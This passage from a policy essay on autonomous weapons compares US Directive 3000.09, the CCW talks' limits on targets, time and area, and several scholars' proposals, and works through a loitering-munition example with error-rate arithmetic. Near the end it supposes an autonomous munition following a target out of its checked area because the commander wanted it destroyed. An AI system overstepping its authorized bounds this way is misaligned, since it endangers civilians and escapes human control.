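He would count planning by a trained and certified staff as enough human judgement to justify a launch. This assumes that the staff can foresee what the weapon will meet and have time to think about it. A checklist can become a formality, just as a twenty-second review can, particularly if a headquarters launches hundreds of weapons a day.

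One of his own examples shows how a plausible rule could permit attacks on civilians. Munitions watch an enemy supply road and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. Three aid lorries would meet that condition, as would three families driving out of a town together. In another example he limits the weapons to attacking armoured or tracked vehicles, which is much safer, but he opposes making such restrictions universal because they would make the weapons less useful.

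The investigations are probably the most valuable part. Deveraux says an accident is inevitable if armies use these weapons. A database would let a crew in one theatre learn from a mistake in another, and would provide the records needed for Lewis's comparison.

### What the American directive requires

Deveraux wrote to fill a gap in Directive 3000.09. The version in force still appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The president's memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. No new text seems to have been publicly reported by early December.

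According to Deveraux, the 2023 text has these main requirements:

- Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before developers build it.
- Tests must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must get further instructions from an operator, and if it cannot reach one it must return to base or destroy itself.
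- The relevant staff must be able to audit it and explain what it does.
- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive already combines certification with limits on time and area. Its testing rules are fairly demanding, but it gives a commander little help in deciding whether to launch. Deveraux notes that it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. He also doubts that anyone can fully explain the behaviour of modern learned systems, and expects the department to rely more on audits after the event.

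The update could weaken these safeguards. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS wants the update to broaden the directive by defining software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, because such software can now do much of what makes a weapon autonomous. The directive could then apply to a targeting system as well as to the drone that attacks the targets it selects.

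AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes an enacted provision on notifying Congress when the department waives the directive. Notification does not prevent a waiver, but it makes it harder for the department to issue one quietly. The provision also covers legal reviews of these weapons.

### Limits on targets, time and area

The CCW talks have produced similar limits without the American approval process. The Group of Governmental Experts said in its 2023 report that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and "the duration, geographical scope, and scale" of its operation. Talks on the later draft text have also covered the number of attacks and ways to deactivate the weapon. These limits are not yet binding, since the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist's *UN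 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

Each limit deals with a different way a crew can lose control. Restricting targets to tracked vehicles excludes most civilian traffic. Limits on time and area mean that what the crew knew at launch is still mostly true when the weapon attacks. A limit on the number of attacks contains the damage if the software is wrong. The ability to deactivate the weapon matters when circumstances change, but if communications are jammed, only a timer or another built-in mechanism can shut it off.

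In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US military developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that hunted for ground targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

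Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would limit autonomous weapons to certain kinds of battle. He thinks they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where fighting depends on judgement that computers lack. He describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, and both his snipers and his machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

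His distinction between settings is reasonable and close to Cummings's. But his own case is odd support for human judgement, since he had good information from people he trusted and still got it wrong. He concedes that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between his sources.

The main weakness of the CCW limits is that they contain no numbers. An hour may be too long over a city and far too short to matter over the Atlantic, so a treaty could hardly set one figure for both. But if each state chooses its own figures, a government can comply by setting limits that its weapons would never reach. Limits on area and time also only reduce the number of things a weapon can get wrong, without making it better at recognising a target.

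### One munition over one square

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search a 10-by-10-kilometre area for one hour. Its target is a mobile air-defence launcher, which it identifies by camera because the enemy has switched off the radar. Jamming has cut the link to its crew. The area contains farmland, two villages and a main road. The munition can attack only once, and it destroys itself if it finds no target within the hour.

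The area is a square 10 kilometres on each side. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour, with a camera that covers a strip one kilometre wide, could search all of it once in an hour. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the square in 12 minutes, so most of the traffic there at the end of the search will have arrived since launch.

Suppose the munition scans 500 civilian vehicles on a flight and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. If the errors are independent and it finds no real launcher first, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is still 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 per cent per flight. In a square with sides of 5 kilometres and a quarter as many vehicles, the chance is about 1.2 per cent.

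| Proposal | Can the flight go ahead? | After an attack on a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Yes, if other weapons make more mistakes on such missions | Count it, and stop the flights if the rate becomes worse than for other weapons |
| Certification | Only if tests on similar ground show it does better than people | Test again, and perhaps make the manufacturer pay |
| Command | Yes, if the commander has good reason to think it can follow her intent | The commander and her unit answer for it |
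| Rules of employment | Yes, if certified staff plan it and an authorised commander approves | Investigate, report and discipline people if they were at fault |
| Limits on use | Yes, if the state considers these limits tight enough | No breach of the limits, though other law still applies |

Lewis's standard favours the munition if the alternative is an aircraft whose pilot would hit the wrong vehicle on 8 per cent of such missions. Cummings's standard might too, but she would want the evidence before the first flight. To show that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000, testers would have to get its error rate below about 1 in 500,000 vehicles, and it would have to judge about 1.5 million different vehicles without a mistake. Her first layer is also hard to apply, because nobody can certify a particular target before the munition has found one, so a senior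 officer can certify only a type of target and the conditions for attacking it.

Deveraux would probably accept the flight if the staff had done their planning. His checklist would make them write down the area, the time and the permitted targets, but they couldn't learn from it, or from the CCW limits, that 5 per cent was too high. To work out the risk of the flight, the staff need both the error rate from testing and the number of vehicles from their knowledge of the area. They could then halve the search time, wait until night when the road is quiet, or send an aircraft instead.

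The proposals conflict most directly if the munition finds the launcher after 50 minutes and the launcher drives out of the square, the only area the crew had checked for schools and villages. A munition that behaved like the vehicle in the story by Hepworth and colleagues might follow the launcher, because the commander wanted it destroyed. Under Devitt's proposal, an officer would have decided before launch whether the munition could follow. Under Directive 3000.09 or the CCW limits, the munition would have to let the launcher go unless an operator could order it to follow.
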